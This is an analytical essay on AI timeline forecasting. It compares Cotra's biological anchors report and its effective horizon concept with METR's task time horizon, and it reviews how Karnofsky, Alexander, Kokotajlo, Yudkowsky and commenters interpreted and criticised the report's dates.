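Filan asked whether effective horizon length was the same as noise in the training signal. Cotra thought the two were related but distinct. If an image classifier gets feedback on only 10% of its answers, it needs more images, but it can process them all in parallel. Making coffee takes several steps in a fixed order, so even perfectly clear feedback comes only at the end. She was fairly comfortable assuming that noise would stay as it was in existing tasks, but horizons had been growing. Systems that played Atari games in 2015 optimized for the next seven seconds, and by 2020 the StarCraft and Dota systems optimized for the next five to ten minutes.

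This is narrower than Cotra's written definition, which counts noise among the things that lengthen a horizon. So Alexander's version is incomplete but close to how Cotra explained the idea herself. Her StarCraft example also blurs a distinction she draws in the report, where she describes the game as a mixture of reflexes, tactics and strategy that a model learns over different timescales.

### METR's task time horizon

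By 2026, "time horizon" usually referred to a different measure, from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley group that tests AI models. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and tested models on the same tasks.

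| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a working week |

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the figures up to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR's confidence interval for that model is wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving little to establish its upper limit. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, gives the figure for Claude Mythos Preview and reports another warning from METR about noise.

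METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR added much longer tasks to its set and found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

A model's horizon also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Lee points out that METR's tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how its agents performed on the company's own research work. In October, their success rate was 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. On that work, the task length at which agents succeed half the time is a few hours at most.

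### Alexander's comparison of the two horizons

In February 2026, Alexander credited Cotra on Astral Codex Ten with introducing "time horizons", a term that had since entered common use. He described her version as a "planning horizon" of seconds, weeks or years, meaning how far ahead an AI would need to plan. Based on METR's results, he considered the seconds anchor ruled out, because models could already do most tasks that take people seconds and were close to managing tasks that take a full day. He also thought the years anchor unlikely, because most human projects take less than a year or can be split into parts that do.

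The two horizons measure different things:

| | Cotra's effective horizon length | METR's task time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | a training problem | a trained model |
| Measures | data needed to tell whether a change to the model helped | how long people take over tasks the model completes half the time |
| Unit | subjective seconds of the model's experience | human working time |
| A higher value means | training costs more | the model can do more |

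Suppose a model has a task time horizon of one working day on METR's test. Its developer might have trained it entirely on next-word prediction, which gives a signal three or four times per subjective second. Or the developer might have set it day-long tasks and told it only at the end whether it had succeeded, which gives one signal every 28,800 subjective seconds. By Cotra's formula, the second method requires about 100,000 times as much compute for a model of the same size. If both methods worked, the two models would get the same score, so we couldn't tell from the score alone how much data each training signal took.

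That undermines Alexander's case against the seconds anchor. The anchor assumes that quick signals are enough to train a transformative model, and today's models support it to the extent that they learned from such signals and can do day-long tasks. The fact that they haven't yet transformed the world doesn't count against the anchor, because its median requirement is 1e31 FLOP. Astral Codex Ten gives 1e23 FLOP for GPT-3 in 2020 and says that effective compute, which combines physical computation with the gains from better algorithms, has grown 10.7-fold a year. That comes to about 1.5e29 FLOP in 2026, roughly a seventieth of the median requirement.

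He argues against the years anchor without addressing Cotra's reason for including it. He suggests that many employees of AI labs may stay for less than a year, which would prove that a chain of people with short horizons can do valuable work. But those employees can already learn quickly when they arrive, and Cotra was worried about how long it might take to train that ability into a model.

Alexander also cites a guess by the AI Futures Project that AI will need a task time horizon of a few weeks to a few months before it can seriously speed up its own development. If so, he writes, Cotra's anchors of seconds, hours and years were all wrong by at least a factor of ten. This wouldn't follow even if the two horizons were the same, because her three ranges run without a gap from one second to 32 years, with the boundary between medium and long at 12 days.

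His claim that the choice of horizon matters less than algorithmic progress is better supported. The short-horizon and long-horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart. Covering that gap would take 23 years at the report's rates, but less than seven at 10.7-fold growth a year.

There is still a case for connecting the two concepts, which Cotra hinted at in a footnote. As far as she could tell, GPT-3 mostly did tasks that take a person less than a minute, which she thought was consistent with a fairly short effective horizon. The AI Futures Project, best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, which Alexander co-wrote, developed the idea before he wrote his retrospective. Its post calls Cotra's report the first discussion of horizons the group knows of, and uses her definition to explain why models do worse on longer tasks. Developers train models mostly on tasks that are quick and easy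 to grade. Perhaps 90% of the training is predicting the next word, and 9% is simple coding problems and short essays. Developers can't have a model practise founding a company a billion times. People have a lifetime of more varied experience, plus whatever evolution built into them.

If this is right, short training signals are one reason why task time horizons are limited. But we can't use this to convert the length of a training signal into a task time horizon, because the group says data efficiency and the amount of training matter too, and its percentages are guesses. In a footnote to the post, the group acknowledges that Cotra defined horizons somewhat differently and that its own definition owes more to the AI researcher Richard Ngo. METR also drew on Ngo when it picked one month as a milestone. He had described a "1-month AGI" as an AI that outperforms most knowledgeable people given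 a month to do the same task. Cotra may have been the first to discuss horizons in AI forecasting, but the measure that became popular is closer to Ngo's.

"Planning horizon" is a poor name for METR's measure too. According to the AI Futures Project, the people in METR's experiments had a time horizon of only about one hour, because they tended to give up on tasks they couldn't solve.

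## Whether the report gave an estimate or a bound

Cotra's model calculates when it will become affordable to build TAI in one way, by training a single very large model with methods like those of 2020. She never thought TAI had to be built this way, so her dates can be read either as an estimate of when TAI will arrive or as an upper bound, a date by which someone could afford to build it even with this expensive method. Cotra argued for the upper bound but then decided to treat the dates as an estimate.

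### The single-model assumption

Cotra defined TAI by its effects to avoid arguments over whether it would be one program or many technologies spread through the economy. But this definition didn't specify a system whose cost she could estimate. She told Filan in their 2021 interview that she used a single model, trained once and copied everywhere, as a stand-in because it was concrete enough to yield a median. The report calls this route the "big model path".

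Suppose the route would work and there is a 50% chance that a project can afford it by 2052. Somebody may also have found a cheaper route by then, perhaps a set of specialised systems or a design not based on today's machine learning. Cheaper routes can only add to the chance of TAI by 2052, so that chance should be at least 50%, and the median date should be no later than 2052. Cotra drew this conclusion herself in a passage that Karnofsky quotes in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, where she wrote that if her analysis was correct, its probabilities "should be underestimates".

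Karnofsky and Ho call this a "soft upper bound". It is soft because either supposition could be false. A big model trained with 2020 methods might never become transformative, and then the cost of training it wouldn't help predict when TAI will arrive. Cotra thought that local search, which improves a system in small steps, could in principle find a transformative model. A project might also be able to afford the computation but lack something else it needs, such as data, and then TAI would arrive later than the model implies.

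Another complication is that Cotra's probabilities cover more than the big model path. When she weighed each anchor, she assumed there were many unknown ways to solve the problem at about that level of difficulty, and she described the big model path only as an illustration. Her weights therefore already include part of the allowance for other routes, and adding that part again would count it twice.

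Some of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers still considered the probabilities low-end figures, partly because they gave more weight to the anchors that required less compute. Cotra settled on "a rough central estimate", neither aggressive nor conservative. She admitted that she was "mentally running together a large cloud of heterogeneous considerations" that a more careful analysis would separate.

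She was clearer about how the errors change over time. She said the model's probability would be too high for a date such as 2025 and too low for one such as 2075. If she was right about both, the true forecast is more concentrated around the middle of the century than the model's curve. In that case, "upper bound" is a fair description of the later part of the curve but a poor one of the earlier part.

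Filan asked how large these outside errors were compared with the uncertainty inside the model. Cotra thought they were considerable but smaller. In the model, the training requirement alone spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

### Karnofsky's summary of August 2021

Karnofsky wrote his summary on Cold Takes for people who had never heard of the report. It is one of four posts that condense hundreds of pages of technical reports, and he warns that it is the densest part of the series. He also narrows the target from Cotra's TAI, which speeds up economic growth tenfold, to what he calls PASTA, AI that can automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.

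He builds the explanation on the neural network anchors because they drive most of the combined forecast. This is fair, since Cotra also placed most of her weight there. He gives the evolution anchor two paragraphs near the end and doesn't name the lifetime or genome anchors in his text. Near the top, he reprints a chart from the report with a separate curve for each anchor. He tells readers that he won't explain what the curves mean, and that they only need to know that each is a different angle on the question. He adds that one can "roughly" take the vertical axis as the probability that someone has developed TAI by a given year, though the report has "some additional nuance".

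Leaving the chart's curves unexplained hides the difference between being able to afford a training run and having transformative AI. It also hides how much the forecast depends on the choice of anchor. A newcomer learns from the chart that most of the curves rise high before 2100, which is the point Karnofsky wanted to make.

Karnofsky gives more space than any other summariser to how the report could be wrong. The argument he hears most often that it is too aggressive is that today's methods can't learn everything a person does, however large the model, because they only recognise patterns and never truly understand. He doubts that pattern recognition and true understanding are deeply different, and he thinks people who make this argument have a poor record of predicting what AI would find difficult. He adds that even if AI does need some breakthroughs, the report would be too aggressive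 only if researchers failed to make them over several decades with plentiful money, talent and computing power.

Karnofsky takes more seriously the worry that computing power isn't the only bottleneck. A developer also has to hire researchers, run experiments and, hardest of all, arrange for the model to make a huge number of attempts at the key task. He originally wrote that the report assumed enough computing power "would be enough to develop transformative AI". After a reader objected that a bottleneck isn't necessarily the only thing needed, he changed the line to say that transformative AI "would (likely) follow".

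On the other side, he lists reasons to think the report too conservative:

- Engineers might program some of the key abilities directly and so avoid part of the training.
- They might find a far more efficient way to train.
- AI products might spread through the economy, bringing in money and ideas, until a combination of specialised systems could automate science without one gigantic training run. He thought this perhaps the most likely of the three.
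- Some technical reviewers thought the report's treatment of task type made the important tasks too expensive to learn.

Karnofsky found the second list more convincing, but his own best guesses were similar to the report's. He explained that he prefers to "err on the conservative side" because he puts the burden of proof on anyone who predicts something extraordinary. One reader was surprised by the word "conservative", since for someone preparing for a danger, the conservative assumption is that it will come soon. Karnofsky answered that he meant being slow to depart from conventional wisdom. This preference makes his dates later, though it isn't based on evidence about AI, and it matters again in his follow-up.

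The most accessible account of the report came from a co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, the organisation that produced it. He discloses this in a footnote. He also calls the report's forecast the one he finds most informative. The summary's long lists of weaknesses make it hard to dismiss as promotion, but the disclosure belonged in the main text.

### The follow-up on bounding

Within a few months, Karnofsky's *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* addressed readers who couldn't see why he gave the method any weight. He agreed with most of their criticisms. The report proceeds as if developers will build TAI by blind trial and error on very long tasks, and he thought they almost certainly wouldn't. He expected useful narrow systems to attract money, data and attention, and to grow broader over the years until some combination of them, rather than a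 single "master run", automated enough of science.

Karnofsky contrasts this with climate modelling. As he understands it, climate modellers include every major factor that could push the temperature up or down, and the result is a best guess at a particular temperature. Cotra left out factors that people could already identify and that were almost certain to matter. Her model therefore can't pick out the most likely year. In his view it can still support claims about which dates would be surprising, and for 2060 his argument runs as follows:

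1. By 2060, on the report's projections, a project can afford about the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing, for models ten times the size of a human brain and for tasks where a single attempt takes an enormous amount of computation.
2. Researchers will have had 40 years to deal with everything else, about as long as had passed since the Apple IIe home computer.
3. Investment and commercial use are already rising, which should bring in more people and data to work on whatever is missing.
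4. It would therefore be at least mildly surprising if nobody had built TAI by then, through brute force or something better.
5. On most subjects he would translate mild surprise into a probability of 60% to 65%. Because of the burden of proof, he lowers it to 50%.

He makes a similar case for 2100, which was further in the future than the first programmable digital computers were in the past. For 2036, he argues only that TAI is plausible. He also gives the range of probabilities he could sympathise with for each year.

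| Chance of TAI by | Cotra's report | Karnofsky's own view | Lowest he finds defensible | Highest he finds defensible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | about 20% | at least 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 2060 | 55% to 60% | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 2100 | about 80% | two in three | one in three | 90% |

The report's figures for 2036 and 2060 are interpolated from its published probabilities, and they give the probability that the training run will be affordable by then. Before the adjustment in step 5, Karnofsky's probability for 2060 is slightly higher than the report's, as it should be if the model gives an upper bound on the date. After the adjustment, his probability is lower than the report's, and his median is eight years later than the model's 2052. The burden-of-proof adjustment alone therefore makes his numbers inconsistent with the upper bound he defends.

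The steps establish less about the upper end of the ranges. Cheap computation is a reason to set a minimum probability for TAI by 2060, but not to cap the probability by 2036 at 50%, because someone could find a cheaper method at any time. Karnofsky supports that cap by arguing that every case he had heard for TAI by 2036 depended on several uncertain assumptions. Long tasks might turn out to be essential, for example, or 15 years might be too short to assemble the training data. That may have been a reasonable judgement in 2021, but it concerns other people's arguments, and the anchors contribute to it only through the long horizon case.

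The lower bound for 2036 predates the report. Cotra told Filan that Karnofsky had published a probability of at least 10% for transformative AI within 20 years in 2016, and that one purpose of her work was to find out whether there was a good argument for it. If a probability of tens of percent within 10 to 20 years looked plausible, Open Philanthropy would spend more on AI risk and could make more specific bets about which institutions would matter. Otherwise it would have favoured slower projects, such as working with high school students. A rough bound was enough for that decision, which helps explain why Karnofsky valued the method more than its critics did.

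His argument for 2100 also relies on the evolution anchor. He writes that by then, on the report's projections, a project could afford as many computations as all animals in history have performed. The report gave that only about even odds, as Karnofsky had noted in his summary. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a later critique, puts the 50% point for this anchor at about 2090. The curve barely rises after that, because algorithms and hardware have reached the limits Cotra assumed and only economic growth still adds to the budget. The critique also argues that the anchor may vastly understate what an upper bound requires. The count does leave out the world the animals evolved in, since it covers only their brains.

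### What readers of the first summary could have known

Karnofsky said that his interpretation was not new and that the report's text was consistent with it. He was partly right, because the report contains the argument for an upper bound. But it also contains Cotra's decision to treat the result as a central estimate, and she published a median and a full curve on that basis.

Karnofsky's first summary also contained most of the first four steps of the argument about 2060. In a passage he quotes at the start of the follow-up, he wrote that over the coming century we will probably go from having too little computation for a human-sized model to having more than even quite conservative estimates require. If algorithms or training methods then became the obstacle, he added, there would be strong incentives and several decades to deal with them.

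But readers would have had to put the steps together themselves, despite the post's framing. The summary begins by describing the series as "focused almost entirely on forecasting one number", the year in which someone develops TAI, and the chart of probabilities by year soon follows. The passage about plentiful computation comes near the end, after his headline dates. He calls the method the best available for a "best guess estimate", but in the follow-up he uses almost the same phrase for what the method does *not* provide. He also changes the comparison with climate modelling. In August he said the report was new and had received much less scrutiny, which suggests that more work could make it as reliable, but in the follow-up he describes the two as different in kind.

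Most lay readers could have learned from the first summary that TAI was likely this century, but not that the dates were a poor guide to the most likely decade. Karnofsky later added a note near the top to refer sceptical readers to the follow-up. Readers who were already convinced had less reason to click on it, though they were the most likely to repeat the median.

### How Ho and Alexander put the point

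Ho states the upper bound more directly than Karnofsky does in his first summary. He writes in a parenthesis in the Epoch AI explainer that training one big model is an unusually brute-force approach, so the date when it could produce TAI is a soft upper bound on when TAI will arrive. He adds in a footnote that TAI's effects need not come from a single model. He also reports that Cotra thought the near-term probabilities were too high and the long-term ones too low. But his table of results uses headings such as "P(TAI before 2030)", which drop the distinction between a bound and an estimate.

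A later literature review by Epoch AI lists the same numbers under "Probability of TAI/AGI by…", without the parenthesis, though the text below its table says that the method estimates when training would be feasible. Hadshar keeps the distinction, describing the output as the probability that the required compute would be attainable in a given year. This wording is only slightly longer, and it shows the reader that a further step is needed to get to TAI.

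In his 2022 post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander summarizes all of Cotra's reasoning in a sentence or two. He explains that she thought a gradual transformation by many technologies might be more likely than a single training run, and that she used the single run as an upper bound. She also saw reasons to regard it as a lower bound, he adds, and compromised on a central estimate. No other write-up covers all these steps so briefly, but Alexander still introduces the report by its forecast dates.

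In his retrospective on Astral Codex Ten four years later, Alexander judged the report only by its dates. He compared the 2050s with current opinion, which he put between the late 2020s and the 2040s. That gap is a serious error if the report gave an estimate. The arrival of TAI in the 2030s would still be consistent with an upper bound, although a bound twenty years too late would be little help to anyone planning. Karnofsky's version is easier to contradict, because he set limits in both directions. Anyone who now expects TAI before 2036 gives it a higher probability than the highest he found defensible.

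Some later forecasters said openly that they were using a bound. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, which its developers describe as most similar to Cotra's work, uses scaling laws to "bound the compute needed to train a transformative model". It then combines that bound with investment, hardware prices and algorithmic progress to get a probability for each year, so its forecast, like Cotra's, is based on a bound on computation.

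### Twelve more orders of magnitude

In both posts, Karnofsky links to a thought experiment that starts from the same intuition and reaches earlier dates. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) imagines a fairy who makes all computers a trillion times faster in 2016, a gain of 12 orders of magnitude ("OOMs"). Over the next five years, DeepMind trains a system with 1e35 FLOP instead of training AlphaStar with 1e23, and OpenAI does the same instead of training GPT-3. Kokotajlo describes five things people could build with that much computation and the ideas of 2020, including OmegaStar, a vastly larger system similar to AlphaStar. He then asks how likely it is that at least one such project would produce TAI.

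Cotra's distribution puts about 50% of the probability within those twelve orders of magnitude. Kokotajlo thought it should be 80% or more. In a reply under *Review of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute"*, he calculated that keeping the shape of Cotra's distribution over this range but raising the total to 80% would give a median in the late 2030s.

Kokotajlo used the fairy only to test intuitions and didn't expect anyone to have a trillion times more computation soon. He argued that if twelve more orders of magnitude would almost certainly be enough, then six are more likely to be enough than Cotra thought, and six were within reach. He thought the reviewers had misread the post as depending on reaching all twelve soon.

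Cotra's published probabilities can be used to check the size of the shift. Raising 50% to 80% multiplies every probability in the range by 1.6, so the new median falls where her model gives 31%. A straight line between her 8% in 2030 and 47% in 2050 reaches 31% in about 2042, somewhat later than Kokotajlo's figure but still ten years before the original median of 2052.

The weak point is the assumption that the extra probability spreads out in the same proportions as the old. Cotra's model reaches 50% in 2052, which is roughly when a project in the model gains the equivalent of all twelve orders of magnitude of computation. Someone could accept the 80% but think that only the last one or two orders would make the difference. That person would think TAI 80% likely by about 2052, but their median might be only a few years earlier than Cotra's.

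One reviewer raised a different objection, that a person who doubts anything like current machine learning will get to TAI first could accept everything Kokotajlo says about the big model path without changing their overall forecast. Kokotajlo conceded that he had spent little of the post arguing that OmegaStar and the rest would be transformative. He thought there was an argument for this, based on extending observed scaling trends, and had hoped the post would start a debate about it.

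Joe Carlsmith, whose study of the brain's computing power Cotra had used, later put the probability at 65% for twelve extra orders of magnitude of compute and 25% for six. From these figures, Kokotajlo guessed that the probability would reach 50% at about ten orders of magnitude beyond GPT-3, or 3e33 FLOP. He entered that figure into a newer forecasting model and got a 50% chance by 2033. At the rates in Cotra's report, a project couldn't afford 3e33 FLOP until about 2041.

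## Yudkowsky's critique, the replies and Alexander's account of both

In December 2021, Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* argued that Cotra's dates were worthless both as an estimate and as a bound, because nobody can predict when AI will arrive by comparing it with biology. Karnofsky replied that most of the critique attacked assumptions the report explicitly does not make. Alexander described the dispute for general readers two months later. All three texts and their long comment threads are public, so readers can check them for misreadings.

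### Moravec's forecast

Yudkowsky wrote his critique as a play of about 20,000 words, in which a character called Eliezer meets a series of forecasters between 1988 and 2020. The first is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had estimated from the retina that a human brain performs about 10 trillion operations per second. He projected in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010, and one did in 2008. In the dialogue, Moravec concludes from this projection that strong AI should arrive around 2010, and that being wrong about the brain by a factor of a thousand would delay it by only ten years.

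Yudkowsky thought Moravec had carefully measured the wrong thing. He argued that the arrival date of AI depends on how much computing power exists, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need to build one with that knowledge. In his view, only the first has a trend that can be graphed, while the third changes as knowledge grows. Biology offers only one data point about the third, and it comes from evolution, which works nothing like an engineer.

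Moravec may never have made the forecast, though. Paul Christiano, one of the report's technical advisers, commented that Yudkowsky had probably misread him. In the passage Christiano took to be the source, Moravec expects $10 million supercomputers to match the brain's computing power before 2010, and $1,000 personal computers to do so by 2030. Another commenter pointed to a heading in the book, "Human equivalence in 40 years", which suggests 2028. Both passages come from Moravec's 1988 book, not the 1998 work in which Yudkowsky wondered whether Moravec had moved to a later date. If the commenters are right, the forecast had not failed when Yudkowsky wrote. His objection to the reasoning would still apply, since the step from fast computers to intelligent ones is just as unsupported for 2028 as for 2010, but the claim in his subtitle that the trick "never works" would lose its main example.

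Christiano, who admitted that he had only skimmed the essay, also argued that anyone who says a forecasting method doesn't work should compare it with another method. He thought forecasts like Moravec's had done fairly well against the alternatives. Oliver Habryka, another commenter, replied that a critic can usefully point out a bad method without having a full replacement. Both have a point. Yudkowsky was entitled to reject the method, but he needed more historical evidence than he gave to claim that it had constantly failed.

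### Computation and the brain's 20 watts

In the dialogue's best-known argument, Yudkowsky compared computation with energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. Yudkowsky argued that they will differ just as much in how they use computation, and that matching the brain's computation only seems a better way to date AI because we know less about that difference.

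In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky said he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if three conditions held. AI would have to improve steadily as it used more power for computing. It would have to show insect-like abilities at roughly insect-like levels of power, then begin to succeed at things like vision and speech just as its power use came within a few orders of magnitude of the human brain's. There would also have to be no better measure. He thought computation, unlike power, met these conditions.

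This is a good answer to the charge that any resource would do. Models improve fairly regularly as developers use more computation to train them, and nothing similar holds for electricity as such. The insect comparison is much looser. Cotra judged that DeepMind's StarCraft system used about as much computation as a honeybee and was about as impressive, but Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he had no idea what the two were supposed to be equally impressive at. Karnofsky's conditions explain why one might count FLOP, but they don't show that the right number of FLOP is anywhere near the brain's.

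Yudkowsky was confident that the right number was lower. He argued that a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do many things at once. A fast chip can imitate that by taking the steps one after another, but a slow parallel machine can't in general imitate a fast serial one. He added that the brain's computation uses roughly half a million times the energy that thermodynamics requires. This second point is odd in an essay where he warns against reasoning from energy, since an organ can waste energy without wasting operations.

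### A route the model does not describe

Before it reaches Cotra, the dialogue has a section set around 2006, when somebody on the internet has added up the computation in evolutionary history and got about 1e43 operations. Yudkowsky says he dismissed the figure at the time as absurdly high. He reasoned that re-running evolution appeals to people who have no idea how to design a mind, and that people would presumably come to have some idea, though he hadn't foreseen gradient descent, the method that trains today's networks.

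Yudkowsky made the same argument against the neural network anchors. He thought that by 2040 developers would have found a method that needs less computation than gradient descent on a brain-sized network. They would be looking for one because the rewards go to whoever succeeds first. Cotra's model does let the computation needed for training fall as algorithms improve. But Yudkowsky objected that developers would switch to a different method instead of making hers more efficient, and that her parameters might not even describe how the new method uses computation.

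Yudkowsky argued against Cotra's assumption of steady algorithmic progress by applying it to the past. If better algorithms halve the computation needed for a task every two or three years, then researchers without the Transformer (the network design introduced in 2017) or anything later should have been able to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with about twice the computation. Researchers with 2006 methods should have been able to play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times the computation of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. He found both implausible. In 2006 nobody knew how to train a network more than a few layers deep, so there was no good way to use extra computation to improve play.

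Cotra replied in the comments that this was not what she meant by a year's requirement. She imagined a large team of good researchers who could buy as much computation as they liked and then had two to five years to find a method. She thought such a team could have matched GPT a couple of years earlier with somewhat more computation, and AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more, though she wasn't sure of the ratios.

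Her definition handles the GPT-2 test, because a team that started in 2017 and worked for two years would have finished in the year GPT-2 came out. It handles the Go test less well, because a team that started in 2006 would have had to finish by 2011, and "several years" early is not ten. Defining the requirement this way also means that nobody can check it directly against the record, because it depends on what an imaginary team would have invented.

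Carl Shulman, a researcher with links to both Open Philanthropy and Yudkowsky's institute, gave the reply that commenters rated highest. He argued that over the history of AI, computation has grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few. More computation helps directly, and it also helps people discover algorithms by letting them run more experiments and try methods that would have been hopeless on older machines. He thought forecasters should also model labour and time, but give computation "pride of place" because it changes the most.

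If that is right, Yudkowsky's second factor, knowledge, partly depends on his first, and the hardware graph is more informative than he allowed. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, was not persuaded. She asked whether the old chess-style search methods could match AlphaGo with any reasonable advantage in computation, or whether chatbots like ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, could compete with GPT-3 at any scale. Mark Xu replied that more computation helps each algorithm within some range but does little beyond it, and that new algorithms mostly extend the range. On this view, researchers tend to find the next algorithm soon after the hardware for it exists.

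Kosoy saw that this could justify treating biology as an upper bound. If researchers always find roughly the best algorithm for their hardware, they should match the brain by the time they have as much computation as it took to produce one. But she also saw that this argument does not support the anchors to which Cotra gives most of the weight. Those anchors assume a brain-sized network trained with 2020 methods, and on Xu's account such a network might already be past the range where more computation helps.

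Chess illustrates how hard it is to separate the contributions of hardware and algorithms. Christiano compared Fritz, which won the computer chess championship in 1995, with modern programs. Modern algorithms would have won that title with about 50 times less computation, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of far more than 1,000. But algorithms mattered more than hardware for reaching the standard of 2015, because the old algorithms hardly improve however much computation they get. Shulman's argument therefore supports putting hardware at the centre of a forecast, but it can't rule out Yudkowsky's worry that reaching human-level AI is more like reaching the 2015 standard than winning the 1995 title.

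### The imagined Open Philanthropy

In the last part of the dialogue, the lines of a character called OpenPhil are Yudkowsky's guesses at what the organisation would say. Some are much closer to the report than others.

| In the dialogue | In the report |
|---|---|
| The median is 2050, with wide uncertainty | Correct |
| Training costs halve every two to three years | Correct, though Cotra also set a limit |
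| The method finds the number of parameters, then the examples, then the cost | True of the three neural network anchors, which carry 65% of the weight |
| Moore's law then gives 2050 | Cheaper hardware is one of three trends |
| Developers will use gradient descent, and the estimate may fail if they don't | Cotra argued that her median could be useful even if they used something else |
| Errors are equally likely in either direction | Cotra thought they roughly cancelled at the median, but not at early or late dates |

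The line about Moore's law is more misleading than it seems, because the Moravec in the dialogue extrapolated hardware progress, whereas Cotra relied most on companies' willingness to spend. For a training run of 1e33 FLOP, which becomes affordable around 2040 at the report's rates, cheaper hardware and better algorithms each contribute a factor of 256, and larger budgets contribute a factor of more than 20,000.

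Yudkowsky also takes the report to imply 10 trillion rounds of gradient descent on a network with 300 trillion parameters, which he says AI developers won't carry out. The parameter count is Cotra's, and the 10 trillion matches Shah's simplified calculation, but the constants in Cotra's worked example give about 650 trillion. The 10 trillion and 650 trillion are both numbers of data points, which developers feed to a network in batches, so there would be far fewer rounds than data points.

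The most important point of dispute is gradient descent, and the report's text supports Karnofsky. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* lists passages in which Yudkowsky treats the report as relying on modern machine learning, and contrasts them with Cotra's argument for an upper bound, which she explicitly extends to a "qualitatively different 'AI paradigm'". About half of the reply is quotation, because Karnofsky had often seen good critics mischaracterise what they were criticising and wanted to avoid doing the same.

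Yudkowsky's broader complaint still stands after the correction. Cotra went on to treat her dates as a central estimate, judging that the reasons to expect AI earlier roughly balanced the reasons to expect it later. Yudkowsky thought they didn't, because knowledge only accumulates. Karnofsky quotes the passage where she makes this judgment and explains it partly as an allowance for the burden of proof. After that allowance, the estimate is no longer a bound, so it is fair to ask whether it is biased in one direction.

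The dialogue discusses the idea of a bound in one exchange near the end, when OpenPhil asks whether the calculation at least gives a soft upper limit. Yudkowsky replies that this assumes the design would work at all, which he thought "probably false". He suspected that a GPT-style network scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level one might expect of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought something close to the GPT design probably would work, given decades to refine it. They disagree about the bound mainly because they disagree about whether the design would work, and neither discusses that question at length.

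OpenPhil then asks how Yudkowsky can be sure the report's dates are too late, since they aren't a soft upper bound if the route wouldn't work. He admits there is "some justice to that" and separates his two claims. He thinks we can learn very little from the report about when AI will arrive, and he bases his claim that its dates are too late on his own view of AI, which doesn't depend on the report. He gives no median, but says he behaves like someone whose median falls well before 2050.

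Elsewhere the imagined OpenPhil character is less useful to the reader. When OpenPhil insists that its model fits the history of computing and Yudkowsky's character asks how, Yudkowsky writes a placeholder for the reply, saying he can't predict it. His character then rejects the reply anyway. This is a joke, and he goes on to explain that anyone looking back can pick out a trend that fits. But he could have asked Cotra, and when she did answer, in the comments, she made a point he hadn't anticipated.

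Yudkowsky also anticipated the defence that the report was full of qualifications. He wrote that a long, careful document with many alternative calculations would probably "give more authority to the whole thing", and that if Cotra was that uncertain, she should have thrown the model away. Karnofsky objected to the portrayal of the report as a "Very Serious" publication, pointing out that Cotra had posted a draft for comment in a few Google Docs and that Open Philanthropy had never promoted it as anything more.

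That is accurate about the release, but it doesn't fully answer the point, because Karnofsky had made the report the main forecast in a series for lay readers a few months earlier. In the comments under his reply, he added that Cotra's work had lengthened his own timelines by showing him that some arguments for early dates were weaker than he had thought. A pure upper bound gives no reason to expect AI later, so the report was influencing its most prominent reader in other ways too.

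Yudkowsky and Karnofsky agreed on more than their titles suggest. Yudkowsky was provoked partly by someone who took offence that he hadn't moved his dates towards Open Philanthropy's. He gave that person's argument to a separate character, Humbali, and made clear that Open Philanthropy did not argue this way. Karnofsky accepted that the report gives people who expect AI soon on other grounds no reason to adopt later dates. He meant it mainly for people who assume AI is nowhere close.

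He also thought Yudkowsky had missed a stronger objection. A commenter called greghb argued that researchers might have enough computation long before they had suitable data and training environments, and that nobody knew how to tell whether a model could learn what it needed from existing data. Karnofsky called this one of the most compelling objections to the report. He still expected people to fund work on the problem once computation was plentiful, and he thought AIs might learn a great deal by competing with one another.

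### Platt's law

Yudkowsky's most quoted jab is Platt's law, named after the writer Charles Platt, that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 forecast had a median of 2050. When OpenPhil mentions that the model has an adjustable rate of algorithmic progress, Yudkowsky says he had been wondering what let the model hit thirty years so exactly.

The forecasters Yudkowsky cites don't fit Platt's law, that AI is always predicted to be thirty years away, very well. By his account, Moravec predicted in 1988 that it would arrive in 2010, 22 years later. Yudkowsky also includes, with some embarrassment, his own 1999 forecast, which was for 2020. The computer scientist Vernor Vinge did predict in 1993 that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years, but he cited Platt in the same speech, and Yudkowsky suspects he was joking.

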